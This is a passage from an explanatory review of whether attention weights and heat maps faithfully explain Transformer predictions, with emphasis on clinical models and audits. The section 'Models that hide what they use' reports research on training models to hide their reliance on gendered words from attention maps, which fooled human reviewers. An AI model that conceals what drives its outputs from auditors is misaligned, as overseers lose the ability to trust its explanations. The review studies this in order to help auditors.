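A heat map that averages attention weights over all 144 heads of Delphi-2M would ignore that each head multiplies its weights by different values. For example, one head might give the temperature a weight of 0.8 and the culture order 0.2, while a second head reverses those weights, so that each token averages 0.5. Before weighting, the temperature's value might raise the score by 0.1 in both heads, while the order's value raises it by 3.0 in the first head and lowers it by 1.0 in the second. The temperature would then contribute 0.10 in total. The order would contribute 0.60 through the first head and −0.80 through the second, for a total of −0.20. The averaged map would show the two tokens as equally important and hide that the order raises the score through one head and lowers it through the other.

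Picking one head causes a different problem, because heads in the same model can behave very differently. *Surgery* (2026) compares two heads of Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The head in the last layer gives a large share of its weight to a single uninformative token, while the head in the first layer gives it little. Brunner and colleagues cite research in which only a few heads had a relevant effect on the output. A developer who searches 144 maps for one that makes medical sense may well find one, but a plausible map is not evidence that its head affected the score.

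### Attention sinks

The uninformative token in that comparison is an attention sink, a token that attracts heavy weight while carrying little information. Sinks are very common. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found them in 99% of heads in the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token of a 64-token text received, on average, more than 0.3 of the weight. With random tokens instead of real text, 91% of heads still had one, so the pattern hardly depends on what the first token means. The first token's value vectors were also much shorter than average.

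Sinks also occur on separator markers in BERT-like models and on patches of plain background in image models, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies. A heat map over a scan might therefore highlight an empty corner. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks on punctuation and language tags in a translation system, and recommends filtering out such tokens before using attention weights for any analysis. Filtering would remove these sinks from the map, but the remaining weights would still leave out the values.

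The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces each row of weights to add up to 1. Even when no token is relevant, a head must assign all of its weight, and a token with a short value vector adds the least to the head's output. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax model must form a sink to solve one kind of task, in which it must gather information when it meets a trigger token and output zero otherwise. A model whose weights need not add up to 1 can solve the same task without a sink. Gu and colleagues likewise found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters when they replaced softmax with a function that lacks this constraint.

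A sink can affect the output even though it contributes almost nothing itself. In the one-head example, the temperature's weight of 0.7 leaves only 0.3 for the other two tokens. If an investigator deletes the temperature, softmax divides the full weight between the lactate result and the culture order in the same proportion as before, giving them 0.67 and 0.33. The head's output then drops from −0.03 to −0.33, a change of 0.30, although the temperature had contributed only 0.07. Deleting the order would change the output by 0.34 and deleting the lactate result by 0.49, so the temperature still has the smallest effect, but by a much smaller margin than the contributions suggest.

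Newer designs reduce sinks by adding a gate, a learned factor that can shrink a head's output towards zero. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their own models, which had only about 1 million parameters. Gating makes the attention weights less lopsided, but the weights don't include the gate's effect. A token with a weight of 0.7 contributes little if the gate shrinks the head's output almost to zero. Some models also have few attention weights to display. According to the same paper, 69 of the 93 layers in the large language model Kimi K3 replace softmax attention with a running memory of fixed size.

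### Different weights, same output

A record might contain two heart-rate readings, taken an hour apart, with identical value vectors. Their keys can still differ, so the head may give the later reading a weight of 0.6 and the earlier one 0.1. Swapping these weights would not change the head's output, because 0.6v + 0.1v equals 0.1v + 0.6v, but the heat map would now highlight the earlier reading.

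Different attention weights can produce the same alert score even when the tokens' values differ. In the one-head example, changing the weights from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.20, 0.49 and 0.31 makes the contributions 0.02, −0.98 and 0.93, which again add up to −0.03. The lactate result now has the largest weight, but the alert score is the same.

Brunner and colleagues proved that, for almost any sufficiently long input, different attention weights can produce the same head output. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them. Let a be one row of weights over n tokens, and let T be the table whose n rows are the vectors f(x). The head's output is aT. Each value vector has d entries, usually 64, so at most d rows of T can be linearly independent. If n is greater than d, some nonzero change b to the weights satisfies bT = 0, and adding b to a does not change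 the output.

The new weights must also be ones that softmax could produce, so they must be positive and add up to 1. To keep the sum at 1, the entries of b must add up to 0, which removes one more degree of freedom and leaves at least n − d − 1. The original softmax weights are all above zero, so adding a small enough multiple of b keeps them positive. When value vectors have 64 entries, an input of 66 or more tokens therefore has infinitely many sets of weights that give the same output. The exception is a head that puts practically all its weight on one token, because the other weights are then too close to zero to reduce.

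Inputs to medical models can easily reach this length. If Delphi-2M divides its 120 numbers per token evenly among the 12 heads in a layer, as is usual, each value has 10 entries. A patient record with 50 tokens is then well past the limit.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how the weights are computed. A head computes them from queries and keys of limited size, so it cannot produce every table of weights. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 random alternative tables per review, and the head could not have produced any of them. They conclude that the weights are more identifiable than the proof implies, but still not reliably unique. Random sampling does not rule out rarer alternatives that a head could produce.

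A fixed model produces only one set of weights for a fixed input, so an investigator can establish what the weights were, apart from rounding, by replaying the computation. The proof undermines the further inference from "the head gave this reading a weight of 0.6" to "the alert depended on this reading". Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In BERT, this removed the peak on the separator marker in the middle layers. The corrected weights can be negative, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another version in which they are non-negative and sum to one.

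### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often this misleads in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. Their test removes the token with the largest score in an explanation and checks how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. If the token's score was positive, confidence should fall. If confidence rises, the token was scored as support for the answer but worked against it, which counts as a violation.

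Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods and eight model designs, and averaged the results over three ways of removing a token. In older, non-Transformer networks with added attention, raw attention weights failed in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random scores. In Transformers, the raw weights failed in 45.4% of cases, barely better than random scores at 46.8%. Multiplying the weights by vector lengths, which are also never negative, lowered the failure rate in Transformers only to 42.3%.

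One example is a restaurant review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model correctly classifies the review as negative, but the attention weights mark both phrases as if they supported that answer. A sepsis display could highlight a normal lactate result in the same way, and a doctor would naturally read the highlight as a reason for the alert.

To test whether the missing sign caused the failures, Liu and colleagues gave each weight a plus or minus sign according to whether increasing it would raise or lower the model's confidence. On one set of reviews, the failure rate fell from 31% to 16%. It fell to 2% when they used the full gradient, which also measures how much the confidence changes.

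The figures for Transformers come from only two models, both of which answer questions about photographs, so they may not hold for patient records. The test also covers only one token per explanation, and removing that token can give the model an unusual input. Raw attention did better than chance on other measures. Removing the most heavily weighted tokens from the Transformers' inputs lowered confidence by an average of 0.136, compared with 0.028 for randomly chosen tokens. The weights therefore gave some information about which tokens mattered, but almost none about whether the top token raised or lowered the model's confidence.

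### What the weights do establish

An attention weight shows how one head at one layer routed information. Engineers can use it to investigate what a head does, for example whether it links a drug to its dose, and to decide where to look for effects they can then test.

Weights of exactly zero, which occur where the software has deliberately hidden a token, support a stronger conclusion. A single zero proves little, since the information may travel through another head or a third token. But in a standard Transformer, information can move between tokens only through attention. If every weight from one patient's record to another's is zero, in every head and every layer, then for that input an auditor can rule out the mixing of records that Placidi and colleagues warned about.

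## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

The arithmetic of a Transformer shows that an attention weight can mislead, but not how often it does. Researchers began to measure this in 2019, mostly on recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time and updates a running vector. The networks processed each text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of those vectors just before the final prediction. Each text therefore had only one set of weights and one heat map, which made the question easier to test than in a Transformer with many heads.

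### Comparing, shuffling and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects, hospital notes and several question-answering tasks.

"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, and the other on how far the prediction moved when each word was deleted. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. A value of 0.4 means that the rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. On most of the classification tasks, the average tau between attention and gradients was between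 0.35 and 0.47, but on posts about hockey and baseball it was only about 0.1.

Jain and Wallace concede that irrelevant words could have lowered these figures, since the order of those words is mostly noise. But they point out that noise should also have weakened the agreement between the gradient and deletion rankings, which was generally much better. The recurrent network seems to be part of the cause. When they replaced it with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. The recurrent network mixes information between words before the model applies attention, much as a Transformer's earlier layers do.

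To test whether predictions depended on the weights, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing the rest of the network. In many texts, the median change in the prediction was small, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. In the film review with the heavy weight on "waste", the model's original output was 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the median change was 0.006.

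They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. The difference was measured on a scale from 0, for identical weights, to 0.69, for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a difference close to 0.69. For the film review, it produced a heat map that highlighted "was" instead of "waste", while the output remained 0.01.

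### The hospital notes

Two of the tasks used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical-care records. One model predicted whether a summary carried the diagnosis code for diabetes, and another distinguished acute from chronic anaemia. The summaries were long, averaging about 1,900 tokens for the diabetes task and 2,200 for the anaemia task.

For diabetes, attention's agreement with gradients was 0.47 in notes without the diagnosis and 0.38 in notes with it, and its agreement with the deletion ranking was 0.44 and 0.38, respectively. The two groups differed much more when Jain and Wallace changed the weights. In the diabetic notes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly, and the adversarial search found only weights that resembled the originals. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words reliably indicate diabetes, and moving weight away from them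 deprives the model of that evidence. In the notes without the diagnosis, very different weights left the prediction almost unchanged.

For anaemia, the agreement between attention weights and gradients was 0.42 for acute cases and 0.43 for chronic ones, and agreement with the deletion ranking was 0.42 and 0.44. Jain and Wallace call their result for diabetic notes the exception rather than the rule, and they report no similar exception for anaemia.

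The diabetic notes had the lower correlations even though their predictions depended most on the weights. A correlation over a whole note is therefore a poor measure of whether the few most heavily weighted words matter. The exception also gives only limited support for heat maps, because it shows that the model needed its weights to recognise diabetes, but not that every highlighted word supported the diagnosis.

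### Removing words until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a test that is easier for attention weights to pass. They ignored everything before the attention layer and tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering it by importance. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of reviews. To remove a vector, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1.

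Removing the most heavily weighted vector usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information. But removing the most heavily weighted vector left the decision unchanged in more than 80% of documents. This is surprising because these models computed attention over whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread across a text, so that any one of several sentences is enough to identify a question about sport.

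They therefore removed vectors one at a time, starting with the most heavily weighted, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For comparison, they repeated the process in random order and in order of gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to each weight. Attention usually beat the random order. But in every model that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In 10 of these 16 models, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the documents.

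Whichever ranking set the order in which words were removed, many decisions changed only very late. For several of the models that computed attention over hundreds of individual words, the typical document had lost nearly all its words before the decision changed. A heat map with three bright words would mislead a doctor about such a model, because removing those three words and most of the others would not change the decision.

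The results depended heavily on how far information had spread before the attention layer. When each vector drew only on its closest neighbours, decisions changed after far fewer removals than in the recurrent networks. When the vectors did not mix at all, attention ranked them about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, not a fail-safe one. They tested only text classification and warned that the multi-headed attention used in Transformers might behave differently.

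### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but disputed the adversarial ones. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for new weights for each text independently, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. The search was also easy because it could adjust 179 weights in an average film review while holding only one number steady, the yes-or-no prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that an explanation can be valid without being the only one.

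Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions in which every word had equal weight. On the news and newsgroup tasks, the F1 score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both from the rest of the study, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Attention made a larger difference on the hospital notes, where equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

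Next they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without an adversary. The weights varied widely in notes on patients without diabetes, so Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes are less remarkable. The variation is still a problem for a hospital, because its heat maps could change after routine retraining on the same data.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then built a more realistic adversary. They trained a second network, with one set of parameters for all texts, to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On the same scale from 0 to 0.69, the adversary's weights differed from the originals by an average of 0.41 for diabetes and 0.48 for anaemia, with no loss of accuracy. Larger differences lowered the F1 score, to 0.690 for diabetes at a difference of 0.65 and to 0.872 for anaemia at the maximum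 difference. A trained network can thus produce quite different heat maps with equally good predictions, but the maps can't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had suggested.

Finally, they tested whether the weights are useful outside the network that learned them. They took a simple network that processes each word separately and fixed its attention weights in advance, except in one version that learned its own. The F1 scores were:

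| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse than the originals for diabetes but just as good for anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the anaemia result partly to the adversary's weights staying closer to the originals than on the other tasks.

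This is good evidence that attention learns which words are useful for a task, but an investigator needs to know whether the original network used those words for a particular patient. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) object to the adversarial test as well. They argue that training a network to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar patterns and therefore similar attention weights. If so, failing to find a very different set of weights may be only weak evidence that none exists.

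Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention weights explain predictions depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation only has to be plausible, alternative weights are not a problem, and people have to judge whether the heat map is convincing. If it has to be faithful, their own adversaries are a reason for caution, and they say that researchers looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" should pause. Incident investigations need faithful explanations, so the reply gives investigators little reason to rely on an untested heat map.

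### Models that hide what they use

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can train a model to give almost no attention to chosen words while it continues to rely on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained their adversary to produce different weights, not misleading ones. In one of the 2019 paper's tasks, models distinguished surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. The altered models gave gendered words almost no weight, but remained more accurate than models that had never received those words. The result held for BERT, a Transformer, as well as for recurrent networks. Checking BERT's heads one by one instead of averaging them would not have exposed this hidden reliance.

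Pruthi and colleagues showed heat maps from the recurrent models to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of predictions when the maps showed the original weights and for none when they showed the altered weights, although both models used gender. They also rated the altered maps almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. The sample was very small, but the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

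A sepsis model that uses patients' insurance status could produce the same attention heat maps as one that ignores it, so a vendor cannot use the maps to prove that its model ignores insurance status. To check, an auditor would have to run a deletion test on the insurance entry, which requires access to the model itself. The results from Pruthi and colleagues show that an auditor who relies on attention maps also has to trust whoever trained the model. Because they trained their models to produce misleading attention maps, their results do not show that ordinary training hides information in this way.

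### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned the purpose of the debate. Most researchers in it wanted to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, usually so that a developer could understand the model. Attribution methods are designed to answer that question and typically take account of the whole computation from input to output. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them directly.

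Convenience is a weak argument for using attention weights as explanations, because common software can compute gradients with one line of code. Most of the alternatives that Bastings and Filippova discuss need no more than one forward and one backward pass through the network. A vendor that can extract attention weights from its own model can therefore usually compute attribution scores too.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some attribution methods have proved unreliable, and that a list of scores, one per word, cannot fully explain a prediction that depends on combinations of words. They also see legitimate uses for attention, citing an experiment in which attention weights trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster. A display that helps a nurse find the relevant paragraph in a long record may be worth having, provided nobody presents it as the reason for the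 model's score.

The choice of tasks may also have made attention look less important than it is. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that using random attention weights barely affects text classification, while using equal weights badly damages translation. A system that drafts a discharge letter from a patient's notes is more like a translation system, so its output may depend much more on attention. But even in translation, where attention plots first became popular, attribution methods matched words across languages more accurately than attention weights did.

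### Training attention to be more faithful

If the problem is that vectors no longer represent their own words, developers could train networks to keep each vector closer to its word. Tutek and Šnajder tried this with recurrent networks. They found that in an ordinary network, almost any single vector could produce nearly the same prediction as the whole text, even if it belonged to a neutral word, so it makes little difference which vectors receive the weight. One of their remedies penalises the network during training when a word's vector moves far from its starting value. Another trains the network to predict hidden words as a side task, so it has to retain information about each word.

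They measured success by how much accuracy fell when they replaced a trained network's attention weights with equal ones. For anaemia, the F1 score of an ordinary network fell from 0.924 to 0.708. With the penalty it fell from 0.913 to 0.599, and with the side task from 0.897 to 0.547. Both methods made predictions depend more on the weights but slightly reduced accuracy. For diabetes, every change to the weights reduced F1 to 0, meaning the model no longer correctly identified any diabetic patients.

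These falls are larger than the 0.04 for anaemia and 0.07 for diabetes that Wiegreffe and Pinter found with equal weights, but their networks had equal weights from the start of training and could adapt to them. A network trained with attention can depend on it heavily even if another network could perform fairly well without it. An investigator has to examine the network that actually ran, so replacing the weights after training is the more relevant test. However, equal weights in a note of 1,900 tokens dilute every informative word, so a large fall does not prove that the heat map had ranked the words correctly.

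Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a recurrent network to attend to the words that human annotators had marked as reasons for a label. The task was to identify how one person or group in a sentence feels about another. Ordinary attention often missed the words that determined the prediction. Guided attention improved performance by 4 to 8 points and was more faithful by their measures, which were based on how far down the attention ranking the most influential word appeared. This training could easily have produced heat maps that only looked right, so it matters that Zhong and colleagues tested faithfulness separately from plausibility.

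In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) gave each word in the vocabulary an extra learned score that does not depend on context, and multiplied the word's attention-weighted vector by it. They then deleted words from the input in order of importance until the decision changed. With the extra scores, the average number of deletions needed on the anaemia notes fell from 220 to 44.

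That improvement comes from a ranking that multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. When Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by attention weights alone, the share of words they had to delete to change the decision fell only from 28% to 24%, and deleting the most heavily weighted word changed the decision slightly less often than before. The modified models also needed fewer deletions in most cases when words were ranked by standard attribution methods. Part of the gain may therefore come from models whose decisions change more easily rather than from better explanations.

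Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof" and warn that a single bad explanation could have consequences when people use it to make decisions. A hospital that buys a model trained for more faithful attention would still have to test the model's explanations.

### What carried over to Transformers

Much of this evidence comes from tests of recurrent networks before 2021, and it does not automatically apply to the Transformers in current medical products. Attention was better placed to explain predictions in recurrent networks, because they had one set of weights, applied directly before the output. In a Transformer, most weights are many steps away from the output. However, a Transformer cannot move information between tokens without attention, so there is less room for its predictions to be unaffected by the weights than there was in the news classifiers.

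Tutek and Šnajder's preliminary tests suggest that attention weights explain predictions less well in deeper networks. On short film reviews, making the weights equal lowered a recurrent network's F1 by 2.8 points with one layer but only 0.7 points with three. They call these results far from conclusive, and did not run this test on hospital notes.

Chrysostomou and Aletras included BERT among their five kinds of network, but they tested an attention layer added on top of it, not BERT's own heads. When words were deleted in order of attention, BERT's decision changed only after an average of 59% had been removed across five datasets, the worst result of the five networks. Using gradients to order the words reduced this to 52%. BERT also accepts at most 512 word pieces, so most of a typical anaemia note never reached it, and a heat map of the remaining text could not have shown what was left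 out.

Tests of Transformers' own attention heads have produced similar results. Liu and colleagues (2022) found that raw attention was only a rough guide to which tokens mattered. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model's tendency to use the word was strongest, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a single head that behaved differently, but an investigator could not have used a heat map built from the same averages to explain why the model disobeyed.

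These few experiments on Transformers support some of the earlier claims better than others. In each kind of model tested, attention carried some information about which words mattered but ranked them imperfectly. Pruthi and colleagues showed directly on BERT that a model can depend on words that receive almost no weight. The evidence is weaker that very different weights would leave a Transformer's prediction unchanged. Brunner and colleagues' proof covers the output of one head, and altering weights throughout a network of many layers is a much larger change than the one Jain and Wallace made.

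*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey that now includes papers from 2025, still describes whether attention weights explain predictions as a matter of debate. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, but suggests they can help detect a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input. A heavy weight on a hospital's name or a scanner label would give an auditor good reason to run a deletion test on it, but the absence of a heavy weight would not justify skipping the test.

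## Attention explanations tested on medical data

Developers of clinical models already offered attention weights as a reason to trust predictions before the 2019 tests on hospital notes. RETAIN, a recurrent network from 2016, had one set of weights for a patient's visits and another for the medical codes within them. Its developers demonstrated it on heart failure. *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* credits RETAIN as the first model that could show why it made a particular prediction. BEHRT applied the Transformer to patient records in 2020, and its developers used attention maps to show which diagnoses in a patient's history the model had connected.

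Displays of attention weights can leave much of the explaining to the reader. *DeepSOFA* describes an intensive-care model that distributes its attention over the hours since admission. For one survivor, the fifth hour received the heaviest weight and kept it for the remaining seven hours. The developers looked at the patient's chart, saw that kidney function and consciousness had improved around that time, and concluded that these changes had contributed to the prediction of survival. But the weights identified only the hour, and the developers relied on their own knowledge of recovery to infer which changes mattered.

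Clinical papers still use attention weights to explain model decisions. *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (2023) suggests that seeing the weights helps clinicians "gain trust" in a model. *Early Prediction and Prognosis in Acute Kidney Injury Using a Biomarker-Aware Transformer* (October 2026) used attention to show which of a 62-year-old man's 475 recorded events the model "relied on most". A review for anaesthetists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (August 2026), warned that attention weights "are not feature importance scores" and that clinical papers often confuse the two.

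### One model trained a thousand times

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, tested whether attention weights stay consistent when a model is retrained. They trained 1,000 variants of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with an attention mechanism. The variants had the same architecture but different random initial parameters. The tasks were to predict death and to classify patients by severity of illness. The inputs were time series of many clinical measurements, so a variant could give high attention weight to, for example, blood pressure at hour six or lactate at hour ten.

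Yadav and Subbian compared the variants' attention scores for the same patients and inspected the weight distributions by eye. The scores for individual patients were significantly inconsistent, and the variants did not consistently focus on the same measurements at the same times. Wiegreffe and Pinter had seen similar variation in some hospital notes with only eight starting points. Visual inspection can show that weights differ, but it is a poor way to measure how much of the difference involves entries that affect the prediction.

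Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions, and that their results challenge its faithfulness. The experiment does not establish the second conclusion, because each of the 1,000 heat maps might correctly describe its own network. It does undermine the common habit of reading a heat map as information about the patient. If the map showed which measurements signal a risk of death, it should not depend so heavily on the random numbers used to start training.

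This matters for an audit even if every version is equally accurate. Suppose the vendor of the sepsis model retrains it in May, confirms that its accuracy has not changed and installs the new version. An investigator who reruns an April alert on the May version might get almost the same score with a different heat map, and could then blame the white cell count in the incident report, although the April map had highlighted the heart rate. No accuracy check would expose the mistake. A vendor could also train several equally accurate versions and sell the one whose maps look most sensible to doctors.

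Other explanation methods can be unstable too. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025), Yadav and Subbian applied 14 methods, including RETAIN's, to predictions of circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. Their main model was a small Transformer that updated its prediction every five minutes. For two patients already in circulatory failure, they compared explanations of consecutive predictions. Explanations based on gradients or on removing inputs changed sharply within five minutes, although the patients' condition had probably changed little.

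Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn which entries to keep and that penalise abrupt changes over time. Such a penalty smooths the map whether or not the model behaves smoothly, so a steady map is weak evidence that it reflects the model faithfully. Two patients are also too few to rank 14 methods. However, a hospital that rejects attention because it is unstable should apply the same test to whatever replaces it.

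### Heat maps on medical images

A vision Transformer adds a class token to the image patches, and this token's final vector determines the diagnosis. The usual attention map shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared these maps with two other methods on four kinds of medical image. The first was Grad-CAM, the technique behind the emergency-department display. The second was the Chefer method, which combines attention with gradients and traces relevance back through every layer.

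For each kind of image, Chung and colleagues trained the same network design from four starting points. One network started from random parameters. The other three had first learned from ordinary photographs, one using labels and the others using DINO and MAE, which need no labels. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for altered views of the same picture, while MAE trains it to fill in hidden patches.

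Medical experts then drew a box around the disease in 50 images of each kind. The table gives the share of images in which the brightest point of the attention map fell inside the box.

| Images | Random start | Labelled photographs | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Breast tumours (MRI) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Inflamed oesophagus | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
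| Bone abnormalities (X-ray) | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

On this measure, attention beat Grad-CAM in 14 of the 16 combinations and the Chefer method in 10, with two ties. When Chung and colleagues measured how much the whole highlighted area overlapped with the experts' box, the Chefer method beat attention in 13 of the 16 comparisons. The three exceptions were all networks that had started from random parameters. Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the single most important spot in an image and the Chefer method for everything else.

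Pretraining affected the attention maps far more than the diagnoses. On bowel polyps, the three pretrained networks were between 99.57% and 99.71% accurate, but their attention maps pointed to the polyp in 36%, 68% and 96% of images. Results also depended on the kind of image. In breast scans, no method located the tumour in much more than half of the images, and Grad-CAM located it in at most 12%.

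The oesophagus network with a random start was one of the worst networks. It was only 69% accurate and missed 39% of diseased cases, but its map pointed inside the experts' box in 49 of 50 images, the best score in the table. If those 50 images were typical, the network classified about 20 of them as healthy, so a map can point to the disease in an image that the network has misdiagnosed. Chung and colleagues attribute the high score to the boxes in this dataset, which were often large and therefore easy to hit.

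Deletion tests don't need the boxes because they measure how removing pixels changes the network's output. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, used them to compare Grad-CAM with attention rollout. Plain rollout, which only combines the weights of successive layers, produces the same map whichever diagnosis a doctor asks about, so they used a version that adds gradients. They tested four Transformer designs on 520 blood cell images and 117 breast ultrasound images, masking the highlighted pixels step by step and tracking the network's confidence. They also ran the reverse test, adding the highlighted pixels to a blank or blurred image.

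Barekatain and Glocker report that Grad-CAM was consistently better, but in their own figures the better method depended on the network and the test. A lower deletion score is better because it means that confidence fell more quickly. With the DINO network on blood cells, Grad-CAM scored 0.27 and rollout 0.36. With the Swin design, which computes attention within small windows of the image, Grad-CAM scored 0.82 and rollout 0.60. On ultrasound, rollout also had the better deletion scores for Swin and the standard vision Transformer, but Grad-CAM scored better in every comparison in the reverse test.

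Grad-CAM was the weakest method against the experts' boxes in the first of these studies and often the strongest in the second. The studies used different images and attention methods, so the results do not contradict each other. But they give a buyer good reason to require a deletion test even when a method scores well against experts' marks.

Researchers can also test attention maps by giving a model a known shortcut to learn. Pathology models often cut a slide into thousands of small tiles and use attention to combine them into one diagnosis. In *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024) altered some tiles so that the alteration correlated with the slide's label, then checked whether the maps highlighted those tiles. The maps generally highlighted relevant regions, but how well they did so depended on the type and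 number of alterations. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a vendor's maps would reveal a stain or scanner mark that the model had learned to rely on.

Attention may suit these models better than it suits deep Transformers because the tile weights act close to the final diagnosis, as attention weights did in the recurrent networks of 2019. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says the maps highlight the patches that drive a decision. But attention weights are never negative, so a bright tile could also have counted against cancer.

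### Agreement with doctors

Agreement with experts makes an explanation plausible, but only a test on the model can show whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network used. An expert's box shows where the disease is, and an eye-tracker shows where a radiologist looked. A network might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Because the drain sits in the affected side of the chest, the heat map could closely match the radiologist's mark, yet the network would miss untreated patients. Conversely, a heat map that highlights a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray would match no radiologist's mark, but it may accurately show what a bad model used.

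Some developers now train models to predict where radiologists look. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) presents GazeX, a chest X-ray model trained on eye-tracking data. The researchers compared maps of its predicted gaze with those of individual radiologists on a scale where 1 means identical. GazeX's maps scored 0.89 against those of each of two radiologists, whose maps scored 0.94 against each other. The match is close, but because GazeX was trained on gaze data, the score mainly shows that the training worked. The model could predict a radiologist's gaze well and still base its diagnosis on something else.

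*Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) makes a stronger claim for a similar model, CoGaze. Its Grad-CAM maps for collapsed lungs highlighted the lung edges and the top of the chest, where escaped air tends to collect, and the paper takes this as a sign of agreement with "expert diagnostic reasoning". But the maps show only locations. A radiologist looks at the edge of the lung for a thin line with no lung markings beyond it, while a bright patch there could mean that the network detected that line, a drain or a difference in exposure.

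Agreement between a model's attention and physicians' judgment might still help doctors if it showed which predictions to rely on. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (Kobayashi, Takamizawa et al., 2023) tested this. A team led from Japan's National Cancer Center trained a Transformer to predict from MRI scans and clinical data whether rectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Even specialists find this hard, because small deposits may not show on a scan and harmless inflammation can enlarge a node. Expert physicians then scored how well the model's attention maps, refined with gradients, agreed with the information they would use themselves.

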